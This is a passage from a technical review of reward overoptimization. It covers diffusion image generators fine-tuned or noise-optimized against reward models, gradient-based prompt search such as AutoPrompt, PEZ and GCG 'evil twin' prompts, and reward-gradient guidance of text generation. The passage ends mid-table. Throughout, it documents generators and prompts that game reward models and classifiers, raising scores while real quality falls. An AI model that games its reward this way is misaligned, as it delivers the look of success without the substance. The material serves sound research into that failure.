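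The papers disagree about the best number of steps to backpropagate through. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, one step gave a lower score than ten, and a randomly chosen number gave the highest. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone unstable, but the simplest version of DRaFT does this successfully. Differences in learning rates, gradient clipping and training length may explain the disagreement. Truncation makes the score easier to raise but does not correct the scorer, so a truncated method can still collapse.

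Truncation may even encourage some failures, because the early steps determine layout while the last ones determine texture and colour. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one generator on the early steps, one on the late steps and one on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators chose the image that was most oversaturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They chose images from the generator trained on late steps much more often. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes overoptimization mainly to applying the same reward at every step.

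Other remedies limit how far the generator moves from the original, but they can't separate improvements from other changes. An adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + αBAx, where W holds the frozen weights, B and A are the adapter's small matrices, and α is normally 1. Lowering α after training moves the generator back toward the original. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, also scored the results with PickScore, and found that lowering α worked better than stopping early or penalizing divergence from the original generator. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a divergence penalty also slows the growth of the reward.

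Clark and colleagues also tried to preserve variety directly. Randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units during training did not prevent collapse, probably because the remaining units still gave high scores to the same kinds of images. Rewarding differences between images restored some variety but made the images overly stylized and lowered their aesthetic scores.

Mixing several scorers helps when their flaws differ. According to Shen, Li and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. If each of four scorers has a bias with a slope of 1 that the others lack, averaging the scores reduces each slope to 0.25. A bias that all four share keeps its slope of 1, and popular scorers tend to share a bias towards smooth images with little detail. Adding a poor scorer may also introduce new flaws. *Pareto-Guided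 Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes that scorers which predict human choices less accurately are easier to exploit.

### Changing the starting noise

The generator's weights can also stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts the random noise from which it makes one image. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, differentiate the score with respect to both the starting noise and any noise added during generation. They prove that one gradient step of size ℓ raises the average score by at least

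(ℓ − ℓ²L/2) × the average squared length of the gradient,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The score therefore rises whenever ℓ is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. The theorem says nothing about whether the image improves, and Tang and colleagues found that some optimized images scored highly but no longer resembled what the generator would normally produce.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, use generators that need only one step, so the gradient cannot grow over a long chain. An image takes 20 to 50 seconds, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier noise optimization through many steps. They limit overoptimization by mixing four scorers, taking at most 50 gradient steps and keeping the noise close to its usual length. For noise ε with d coordinates, they add the term

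(d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2,

which is largest when the length is √(d − 1), close to that of typical random noise.

With SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, the choice of scorer had a clear effect. Colour accuracy here measures whether objects have the colours the prompt asks for:

| Scorer optimized | Colour accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 5.48 |
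| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

CLIP and ImageReward improved the match to the prompt but lowered the aesthetic score, while the mixture improved both. The colour test is not fully independent of ImageReward, because it uses a question-answering version of BLIP, the network from which Xu and colleagues built ImageReward. This may partly explain ImageReward's large gain.

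Other evaluations also showed an improvement. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt asks for, SD-Turbo's score rose from 0.49 to 0.62. In a user study with longer prompts, people preferred the optimized images to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones in 77% of comparisons. Variety also increased, so gradients do not always cause collapse. One likely reason is that each image has its own optimized noise, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that all images share.

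Keeping the noise at its usual length is a weak safeguard, because a vector of all ones has almost exactly the length of typical noise, yet random sampling would practically never produce it. Tang and colleagues therefore penalize noise with improbable statistical properties, but this may not be enough. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *MIRA* that small changes to the noise can produce very different images, and that Tang and colleagues' method can still lose the subject of the prompt. For a prompt requesting a fly, the method produced an image that had a high aesthetic score but did not contain a fly.

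Zhai and colleagues instead penalize an estimate of how far the distribution of output images has moved from that of the original noise. In a human study, people preferred their images to those from Tang and colleagues' method in 80.3% of comparisons, even though their images had a lower average reward. They also tested darkness as the reward, and the earlier method produced almost black images that left out the white cat specified in the prompt. The gradient did lead to darker images in that case, but the reward didn't measure anything else the user wanted.

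### The same failures without the gradient

If the gradient were the main cause of overoptimization, methods that use only the score should avoid it. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this with FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, and a later version of HPSv2 as the reward. They compared ReFL and DRaFT-LV with DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several images per prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts. The human columns below give the percentage rated "excellent":

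| Generator | Reward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 5.3 |

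ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO reached almost the same reward, which makes this a fairer comparison than the earlier ones. All three received fewer overall "excellent" ratings than the untuned generator. DanceGRPO, the only one that doesn't use the reward gradient, ranked between the other two on these ratings and had the lowest GenEval score. The ranking among the three is uncertain because DRaFT-LV's decline is small enough to be due to chance, and Shen, Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two gradient methods. But avoiding the reward gradient did not prevent the decline, and it took 20 to 30 times as much computing.

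Xu and colleagues had seen a similar decline with RAFT, which repeatedly generates images, keeps those that ImageReward scores highly and trains the generator on them. The trained generator's win rate against the original fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Training the generator on its own images may have caused part of that decline. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of methods related to DanceGRPO, describes the same pattern more generally, with artefacts, oversaturated colours and falling quality while the reward keeps rising.

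Most of the documented failures therefore seem to come from optimizing an imperfect reward too far, whatever the method. Using the gradient adds instability when denoising chains are long, and it over-optimizes sooner. It can also reach images that selection would almost never find. Keeping the best of n images can make no image more than n times as likely as before, so an image that the generator produces once in a billion attempts remains very rare at n = 16. Repeated gradient steps have no such limit. But when good images are rare, methods that steer many candidate images by score alone may need very large numbers of candidates, as *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

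The last two rows of the table show that changing the reward can matter more than changing how the gradient is passed back through the generator. Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished image, then uses its knowledge of the noise to recover a clean image in one step, even from early, very noisy stages. This lets the gradient reach the early steps without passing through a long chain of later ones. But with the ordinary reward, its images still received fewer "excellent" ratings than the untuned generator's, so applying the reward at the wrong steps cannot be the whole explanation.

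SRPO uses the same gradient path but subtracts two scores for the same image. HPSv2 scores an image by comparing its vector f with a vector for the prompt. SRPO adds a phrase such as "Realistic photo" to the prompt to obtain the vector C₁, and an unwanted description such as "CG Render" to obtain C₂. The reward becomes

f · C₁ − f · C₂ = f · (C₁ − C₂).

Any bias that HPSv2 has under both descriptions, such as higher scores for red images, cancels from the score and its gradient. The share of images that annotators rated "excellent" overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%, although the ordinary HPSv2 score did not change. SRPO had an advantage in this test because it targeted realism, which the annotators rated directly. But it also beat the untuned generator when that generator's prompts included words for realism, so the gradient contributed something that prompting did not. The method works only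 for qualities that HPSv2 can detect. For "Cyberpunk", a rare style in HPSv2's training data, it produced grid-like artefacts, and people rated most of the images about the same as the original generator's.

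## Optimizing prompts by gradient: what words the gradient selects

Unlike an image generator, which can pass a gradient through its pixels, a text optimizer has to end up with real tokens. Most research on choosing tokens by gradient concerns prompts, and most of its methods maximize a language model's probability of a desired answer, not a reward model's score. They still test whether gradients through a language model lead to meaningful words, which reward-guided writing depends on. Similar results are plausible for reward models, since most are language models with a new output layer, but these experiments do not show it directly.

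Prompts also differ from responses in that an unreadable prompt succeeds if it makes a model more accurate, while an unreadable response fails whatever its score, because people have to read it. The "textual gradients" in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) are written critiques of a prompt, not derivatives. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that supplying wrong answers during this kind of optimization did not significantly lower accuracy.

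### Ranking swaps and rescoring them

*HotFlip* chooses changes by a first-order estimate of each swap's effect on the loss. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search that keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts at each step. For each text, the search computes a new gradient, estimates the effect of every further change and adds the estimate to a running total. It ranks the texts by these totals rather than by the actual loss, so errors in the estimates can accumulate.

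Ten rounds of changes take only about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. The search made a news classifier misclassify more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search that tried random character changes did much worse, so the gradient helped find changes that fool the classifier.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added an exact check. They used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in blanks, and rewrote each task as a blank to fill. For sentiment, the input was a film review, then a few "trigger" tokens that were the same for every review, then a blank. The model's probabilities for words such as "marvelous" and "worse" in the blank determined the classification. The search improves one trigger token at a time:

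1. Compute the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to that token's embedding, over a batch of examples.
2. Multiply the gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and shortlist the 10 to 100 tokens with the highest products. The current token's own product is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking.
3. Insert each shortlisted token into the prompt and run the model on a second batch to find the actual probability of the correct answers.
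4. Keep the token with the highest probability.

In the earlier table of token swaps, candidate C had the best estimated change and the worst true change. Step 3 would have rejected C and chosen B.

With these prompts, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a hand-written prompt. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. These comparisons do not include an equally long search over random candidates, so they are better evidence that searching improves prompts than that the gradient does.

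The best prompt for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. Some of these words suit a film review, but they don't form a phrase. The prompts for retrieving facts were similar. To make BERT name an athlete's position, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which includes terms from several sports.

Whether the search helped depended on the hand-written prompt. For naming the genre a musician plays, the hand-written prompt was right 0.8% of the time and AutoPrompt's 55.4%. The hand-written prompt "is the capital of" already states its relation clearly, and it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for AutoPrompt's.

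The search could also find shortcuts. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and the training answers out of the fact prompts, because the search might otherwise have put common answers into the prompt. When one label was much more common than the others in the training data, the prompts often just made that label more likely.

Several later studies use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which shortlists token swaps for every position in the prompt, scores a random sample of them exactly, and keeps the best one.

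### Keeping a continuous prompt

Another approach takes ordinary gradient steps in embedding space and moves to the nearest real token after each one. Small steps can then have no effect. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient step from 0 is 0.2 toward 1. The optimizer moves to 0.2, returns to 0 because that is the nearest token, and repeats this indefinitely.

PEZ, from Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids this by keeping a continuous prompt P throughout. Each step finds the nearest real tokens P′, computes the gradient of the loss L there and applies it to P:

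P ← P − γ · ∇L(P′), where γ is the step size.

In the example, P moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6, the nearest token is the one at 1, so PEZ computes the next gradient at that token. A method that scores real tokens but applies the gradient to a continuous stand-in is called a straight-through estimator. It never scores a point between tokens, but it assumes that the gradient at one token gives information about the direction to the next.

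Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that describe a given image. The search maximized the match between prompt and image according to CLIP, and Stable Diffusion then generated new images from the prompt. For a picture of a campfire under the stars, the prompt contained "milkyway" and "campfire" along with fragments that were not words. A larger version of CLIP, which had not guided the search, compared the new images with the originals. On one large collection of web images, the scores were:

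| Prompt | Length in tokens | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 |
| Gradient steps, nearest token after each | 8 | 0.689 |
| Generated caption plus keywords from a large list | about 77 | 0.707 |
| The same, cut short | 8 | 0.539 |
| Continuous vectors | 8 | 0.408 |

The continuous prompt did worst, even though Stable Diffusion used the same text encoder as the CLIP model that guided the search. The search probably tuned the prompt's vectors to peculiarities of CLIP's score that do not affect image generation. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to have prevented much of this, but not all. Longer PEZ prompts kept improving the score that the search maximized, but similarity between the images peaked at about 16 tokens.

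Continuous prompts gave more accurate classification than PEZ prompts when tested on the same model used in the search. GPT-2 Large, an older language model with 774 million parameters, classified 93.4% of film reviews correctly with a continuous prompt and 88.1% with a PEZ prompt. For news topics, the figures were 92.8% and 76.9%. One PEZ prompt for film reviews began "negative vibeThis immatureollywood", which again has relevant vocabulary but no syntax.

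### Why a continuous optimum cannot be read as words

A tempting way to interpret a continuous prompt is to list the token nearest to each of its vectors. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by trying to make continuous prompts spell out unrelated text while still solving a task. They chose 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from the web and other sources. For each target they trained a continuous prompt for GPT-2 Large to minimize

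task loss + 0.01 × (squared distance from the target's embeddings / number of tokens).

The search started at the target's own embeddings. Khashabi and colleagues compared the results with continuous prompts of the same length that they had trained on the task loss alone:

| Task | Accuracy, task loss only | Accuracy, tied to unrelated text | Word overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
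| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Accuracy fell by between half a point and two points. One prompt that classified film reviews read, word for word, as a line of computer code that limits a number to a range. Tying prompts to a correct description of the task worked no better than tying them to unrelated text, with average relative losses of 1.6% and about 1.4%, respectively.

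This is possible because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of embedding space. GPT-2 Large's embeddings have 1,280 coordinates, so a 14-token prompt has 17,920 numbers that an optimizer can adjust slightly without changing any nearest token. Disguising prompts was easier with larger models, and the relative loss on film reviews fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

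Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pulled the prompts toward unrelated text, so their experiment does not show how often an ordinary search produces a misleading prompt. Some of their examples suggest that the task can still affect which words the search picks. When a prompt for film reviews differed from its target text, the new word was often "terrible", and in the examples they give, the prompts with that word were one or two points more accurate than exact copies of the target.

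The result does show that the nearest words do not explain why a continuous prompt works. The same applies to a response whose embeddings an optimizer has moved to raise a reward model's score. The high score is for the vectors, and the words nearest to them may score no better than the original response. A readability term does not help if it is computed only on the nearest words, because the optimizer can then choose readable but irrelevant words and raise the score through small offsets from them. The real-token test would detect this, and PEZ in effect applies that test at every step.

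### Gibberish without input gradients

If input gradients caused unreadable prompts, a search that doesn't use them should find readable ones. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning instead. They inserted a small trainable network into a frozen language model, which then wrote prompts one token at a time. The reward depended on how well a second model did the task with each prompt, and the method never differentiated through that model.

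The prompts were still gibberish. One that made GPT-2 rewrite the sentiment of a restaurant review read "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Annotators scored the rewritten reviews from 1 to 5, and rated the optimized prompt's reviews higher than the hand-written prompt's on preserving the content (4.41 to 4.25) and on sentiment (4.68 to 4.38), but slightly lower on fluency.

With 16 training examples per class, five-token RLPrompt prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt. Deng and colleagues ran AutoPrompt themselves, on far less data than Shin and colleagues had used, so its score may understate what it can do. Still, RLPrompt found prompts that were both effective and unreadable without using the input gradient, so the gradient is not necessary for either result.

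A simpler explanation is that neither method rewards readability. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, and only a tiny fraction of them are English phrases. If even a small share of the rest work well, a thorough search will probably find one of them before it finds an English phrase that works.

Optimizing prompts with reinforcement learning can also produce shortcuts. Deng and colleagues warn that a reward based only on the correct label's probability can favour prompts that push the model toward one class whatever the input, so they added a large bonus for classifying an example correctly.

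### What fluency penalties cost or gain

The obvious remedy is to reward readability directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, present FluentPrompt, which takes noisy gradient steps, moves to the nearest tokens after each one and minimizes

(1 − λ) × task loss − λ × log-probability of the prompt.

They measured readability by perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the actual text. A model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257, while ordinary prose usually has one below 100. With λ = 0.003 and ten-token prompts, they obtained these averages:

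| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Typical perplexity, no penalty | Typical perplexity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 940,000 | 19,000 |
| Product reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 1,700,000 | 34,000 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | 3,400,000 | 25,000 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but the typical prompt was still far from readable. Shi and colleagues also give readable examples, such as the name Kubrick followed by an opening quotation mark and "The Shining", which gave 87.5% accuracy on film reviews.

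The gain on product reviews was probably large because the search without the penalty had gone badly. PEZ reached 87.7% on the same task without a penalty and 87.8% with one. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference on the model used for the search. When they moved the prompts to four larger models, average accuracy was 0.3 to 2.2 points higher with the penalty, but these differences were within the margin of error.

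Other searches performed worse when constrained to produce fluent text. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used GCG to look for prompts that would make a chat model respond as it did to a given natural prompt. It compared prompts by how probable each made the original responses. The prompt found with a fluency penalty came closer to the natural prompt than the one found without it in only 30 of 100 cases. Restricting the vocabulary to common English tokens did not clearly hurt performance. Deng and colleagues constrained fluency much more tightly, which produced prompts such as "I love my life (". The prompts' perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving a review's content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4.

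A weak penalty may help by keeping the search out of poor regions, but a strict one excludes most of the prompts that work. If the search were optimizing a response instead of a prompt, a lower score under a strict penalty would not necessarily be a loss, because people could not read the excluded texts.

Readable prompts can also work for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts were related to the topic and also corrected the model's bias toward certain answers. GPT-2 tends to favour common answer words. If it favours "positive" even without a review, putting "disappointing" in front of every review can make the two answers more evenly likely. The word then adjusts the threshold rather than serving as an instruction. Shi and colleagues used both properties to search for prompts without labelled examples, and accuracy was on average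 7.0 points higher than with a strong existing method. A readable word that raises a reward model's score could likewise be offsetting a bias, so its ordinary meaning is not enough to explain the gain.

### What the unreadable prompts contain

Many unreadable prompts carry meaning that a model can use. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", a search by Melamed, McCabe and colleagues found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The topic is intact, and "két" is Hungarian for "two". They also asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt from 100 responses, and it gave "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The original responses were typically about 40 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, but more than 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's version. GPT-4's question is better English, but it leaves out the request for exactly two ways. The garbled prompt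 also had an advantage because the search had optimized it for this measure.

Transfer to other models is a more independent test. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues gave 100 such prompts to other chat models, and GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original request. It gave the top rating to 75% of Gemini Pro's responses, 62% of GPT-4's own and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. The prompts therefore did not depend only on quirks of one network. However, the searches had started from GPT-4's guesses, so some of the shared meaning may have come from those guesses and not from the gradient.

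Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what the individual tokens do. They used a version of GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, write exactly the same continuation as a natural prompt. They then deleted tokens, and replaced each remaining one in turn with each of 10,000 common tokens. The tokens fell into four groups:

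- **Useless tokens**, about 20% of the total, could go without changing the continuation. Many were digits, punctuation or fragments of code. They were probably there only because the search had to fill ten positions.
- **Fillers** had to be present, but hundreds of unrelated tokens would do as well.
- **Keywords** had few substitutes, and these were often close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
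- **The last token** was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually led into the continuation as naturally as in ordinary text.

One prompt that produced a critic's verdict on a film contained the word "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark. The four researchers, who knew the continuation, also marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so the prompts are partly intelligible in hindsight. The search finds a few relevant words and a suitable ending, and the rest is unconstrained.

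Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the analysis to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories. They deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's responses changed. A single token usually mattered far more than the rest. In base models, which have had no training as chatbots, it was most often a punctuation mark and next most often a noun. Natural prompts showed the same pattern. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", deleting the full stop had about twice the effect of deleting "Tom".

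Melamed, McCabe and Huang could search the training data of two models, and for both, optimized prompts used tokens that were rarer in that data than those in natural prompts. They suggest that rare tokens may produce a stronger signal during the search because the model has learned less about them. If so, the input gradient favours the tokens that training has constrained least. The same could happen in a reward model, since many tokens appear in few or none of its preference pairs.

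The models also processed optimized and natural prompts differently. A simple classifier that saw only a few of a layer's activations could reliably tell the two apart. In chat models, the internal representations of an optimized prompt and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and came together again in the last few. Yet in most layers, setting the most distinctive activations to zero did not affect one kind of prompt much more than the other. Optimized prompts therefore do not seem to depend on a separate mechanism that one could switch off. Melamed, McCabe and Huang propose using the classifier to flag optimized prompts before a model answers them.

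## Steering text generation with reward gradients

Methods for steering text generation combine a scorer's gradient with a language model that keeps the text fluent enough for people to read. Several recent studies use a reward model as the scorer and evaluate the finished text, so they offer the most direct evidence on whether a reward model's gradient leads to better writing.

Methods for steering text generation with reward gradients grew out of work on controlling narrow attributes such as sentiment or topic. PPLM (Dathathri et al., 2020) uses a classifier's gradient to adjust a language model's key-value pairs, the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. COLD (Qin et al., 2022) adjusts a whole response at once. It represents the response as a table of logits, moves the logits along a gradient with added noise, and then picks tokens from among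 those the language model ranks highest.

### From the embedding gradient to token probabilities

At each position, let zₖ be the language model's logit for token k and qₖ the resulting probability. If Eₖ is the token's embedding in the reward model's table, the soft embedding is ē = Σ qₖEₖ. Let f be the reward model's input gradient at ē. The chain rule gives the effect of each logit on the reward:

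∂R/∂zₖ = qₖ · (Eₖ − ē) · f.

The factor (Eₖ − ē) · f is the first-order estimate of how much the reward changes when token k replaces the soft embedding. A gradient step raises the logits of tokens with a positive estimate and lowers the rest. The factor qₖ keeps the step small for tokens to which the language model assigns low probability. If two tokens both have an estimate of +1, one with a probability of 0.3 has a gradient of 0.3, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a gradient of 0.0001. When the language model is almost certain of a token, Eₖ nearly equals ē for that token, and the logits hardly change. The reward gradient therefore changes the logits mainly where the language model is uncertain.

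*TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of guidance to a diffusion language model, which refines all positions of a response together over about 100 steps. At each step, the method feeds the soft embeddings to a reward model, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the logits, and adds a multiple of that gradient to the logits, much as classifier guidance does for images. The model won 63.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval without guidance, and a guidance weight of 0.25 added about three percentage points. The paper does not compare this gain with the gain from picking the best of several unguided responses.

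### Soft embeddings, real tokens and mixtures

Tejaswi and colleagues compare computing the gradient at three different inputs, because reward models may be unreliable on soft embeddings. They use diffusion models that start with every position masked and reveal tokens gradually. Before each reveal, their algorithm takes a few gradient steps on the logits of the still-masked positions.

Their method, EntRGi, combines two earlier ones. The first feeds the reward model the soft embedding. The second, APS, which Rout and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples a real token and uses a straight-through estimator. Write e for the sampled token's embedding. APS computes

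ē + stop(e − ē),

where "stop" tells the software to treat the term in brackets as a constant when it differentiates. The value of the expression is e, so the reward model sees a real token. Its derivative is that of ē, so the gradient can still reach the logits.

Each choice causes a different error. The vocabulary error is the distance from the reward model's input to the nearest real token. The approximation error is the distance from that input to ē, the point to which the algorithm applies the gradient. EntRGi mixes the two inputs with a weight w between 0 and 1:

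| Method | Input to the reward model | Vocabulary error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft embedding | ē | Distance from ē to the nearest token | 0 |
| APS | e | 0 | ‖e − ē‖ |
| EntRGi | (1 − w) · ē + w · e | At most (1 − w) · ‖e − ē‖ | w · ‖e − ē‖ |

The weight is w = H / log K, where K is the vocabulary size and H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ is the entropy of the language model's token probabilities. The weight is zero when one token has all the probability and one when all tokens are equally likely. EntRGi therefore relies on the soft embedding ē when entropy is low, because ē is then close to a real token, and moves toward real tokens when entropy is high.

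The earlier two-dimensional example, with reward R = 4u + v − u², shows both errors. Suppose the language model gives probability 0.5 each to the token at (1, 1), which scores 4, and token C at (4, 1), which scores 1. A good update would make C less likely, which requires a negative slope in u.

| Input | Slope in u | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Soft embedding, (2.5, 1) | −1 | Less likely, as it should be |
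| APS, when it samples (1, 1) | +2 | More likely |
| APS, when it samples C | −4 | Less likely |
| EntRGi, vocabulary of 100,000 | −0.8 or −1.2 | Less likely |

APS is right on average here, but its individual updates conflict. The soft embedding does better because this reward is smooth between tokens. Adding the term g from the theory section with k = −2 leaves every token's score unchanged but makes the slope at the soft embedding +5.75, which points toward C. EntRGi's slope now points toward C too, while the average over APS's two samples is still negative. The best method therefore depends on how the reward model behaves between tokens, which preference training leaves largely undetermined.

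Tejaswi and colleagues argue that EntRGi resolves the conflict between the two errors because w approaches 1 when entropy is high. In practice, w seldom gets close to 1. The maximum entropy for their models is about 11, and they describe 4 to 6 as moderate to high. An entropy of 5 corresponds to choosing among about 150 equally likely tokens, but it gives a weight of only 0.45. The reward model then receives a point roughly midway between a real token and an average of many, so the vocabulary error may still be large.

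The weighting seems to matter in experiments. Reversing it, so that real tokens were used mainly where the model was confident, lowered the average reward on one set of prompts from 2.20 to 1.79.

### Scores against best-of-4

The main experiments used Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, and 320 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For each prompt, every method wrote four responses of up to 128 tokens. The guided methods took three gradient steps before each reveal, using a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. LMUnit, a separate judge with 72 billion parameters, graded responses from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and harmlessness. The reward columns give the average score of the best response among the four:

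| Method | RewardBench 2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no gradient | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft embedding | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

All these rewards are for finished text, so the gains hold for real tokens, not only for vectors that match no token. The judge also graded EntRGi's responses higher than best-of-4's, by 0.10 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.07 on JudgeBench. The difference on RM-Bench was 0.02, about the size of the standard error. EntRGi's advantage over plain soft embeddings in the judge's grades was at most 0.03 points, so most of the benefit comes from using the gradient at all.

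The gap also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. The table uses a temperature of 0.7. At 0.1, unguided responses to the same prompt had almost equal scores, so best-of-4 gained little by picking the highest-scoring one. At that temperature, the judge gave best-of-4 a grade of 3.74 on RewardBench 2 and EntRGi 4.22. Raising the temperature increased best-of-4's grade to 4.15 without any gradient.

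A weaker reward model made the gradient less useful. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, EntRGi increased the best reward from 4.09 to 4.49, but the judge's grade fell from 4.01 to 3.98. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, the grade rose slightly, from 4.06 to 4.09.

Gradient steps also take time. With one step per reveal, EntRGi ran about as fast as best-of-4, and with the three steps used in the main experiments it ran about half as fast. A fair comparison for those results would be best-of-8, which Tejaswi and colleagues do not report. Their speed test, on 32 prompts, allows a rough estimate:

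| Method | Prompts per second | Best reward, 0.6B reward model | Best reward, 1.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.31 | 1.89 | 2.49 |
| EntRGi, one step | 0.29–0.31 | 1.77 | 2.64 |
| EntRGi, three steps | 0.14–0.16 | 2.16 | 2.80 |

Sampling four responses instead of two raised the best reward by about 0.4 with either reward model. If another doubling added slightly less, best-of-8 would reach about 2.2 with one reward model and 2.8 with the other, the same as EntRGi with three steps. The gradient may therefore find no higher rewards than extra sampling for the same computing time.

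The judge's grades are also limited as evidence, because Dream and the judge are both built on Qwen2.5 and the reward models in these tests are built on its successor, Qwen3, so all three may share preferences that people do not. In one published example, the task is to explain to a five-year-old why the sky is blue. EntRGi's answer opens with "Well, honey", which Tejaswi and colleagues count as a personal touch. Human raters might agree or find it irritating, but the study did not include any.

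Tejaswi and colleagues also trained diffusion models on the models' own guided responses. For the same number of training steps, this method reached a higher average reward than a standard reinforcement learning method that uses only the reward score, by up to 0.90 points. It was faster in clock time in only one of four settings. They did not report the judge's grades for this experiment, so whether the text also improved is unknown. If they measured the reward on the guided responses used for training, part of the advantage would come from the guidance rather than from what the models had learned.

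### Taking more gradient steps

Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps per reveal from one to five and write that the judge's grade "collapses" beyond four. Their detailed scores show a much milder change. Averaged over the three reward models, they are:

| Gradient steps | RewardBench 2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
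| 1 | 6.05 | 4.28 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 7.55 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 4.27 | 4.44 | 3.96 | 7.68 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 4.26 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 7.89 | 4.08 |
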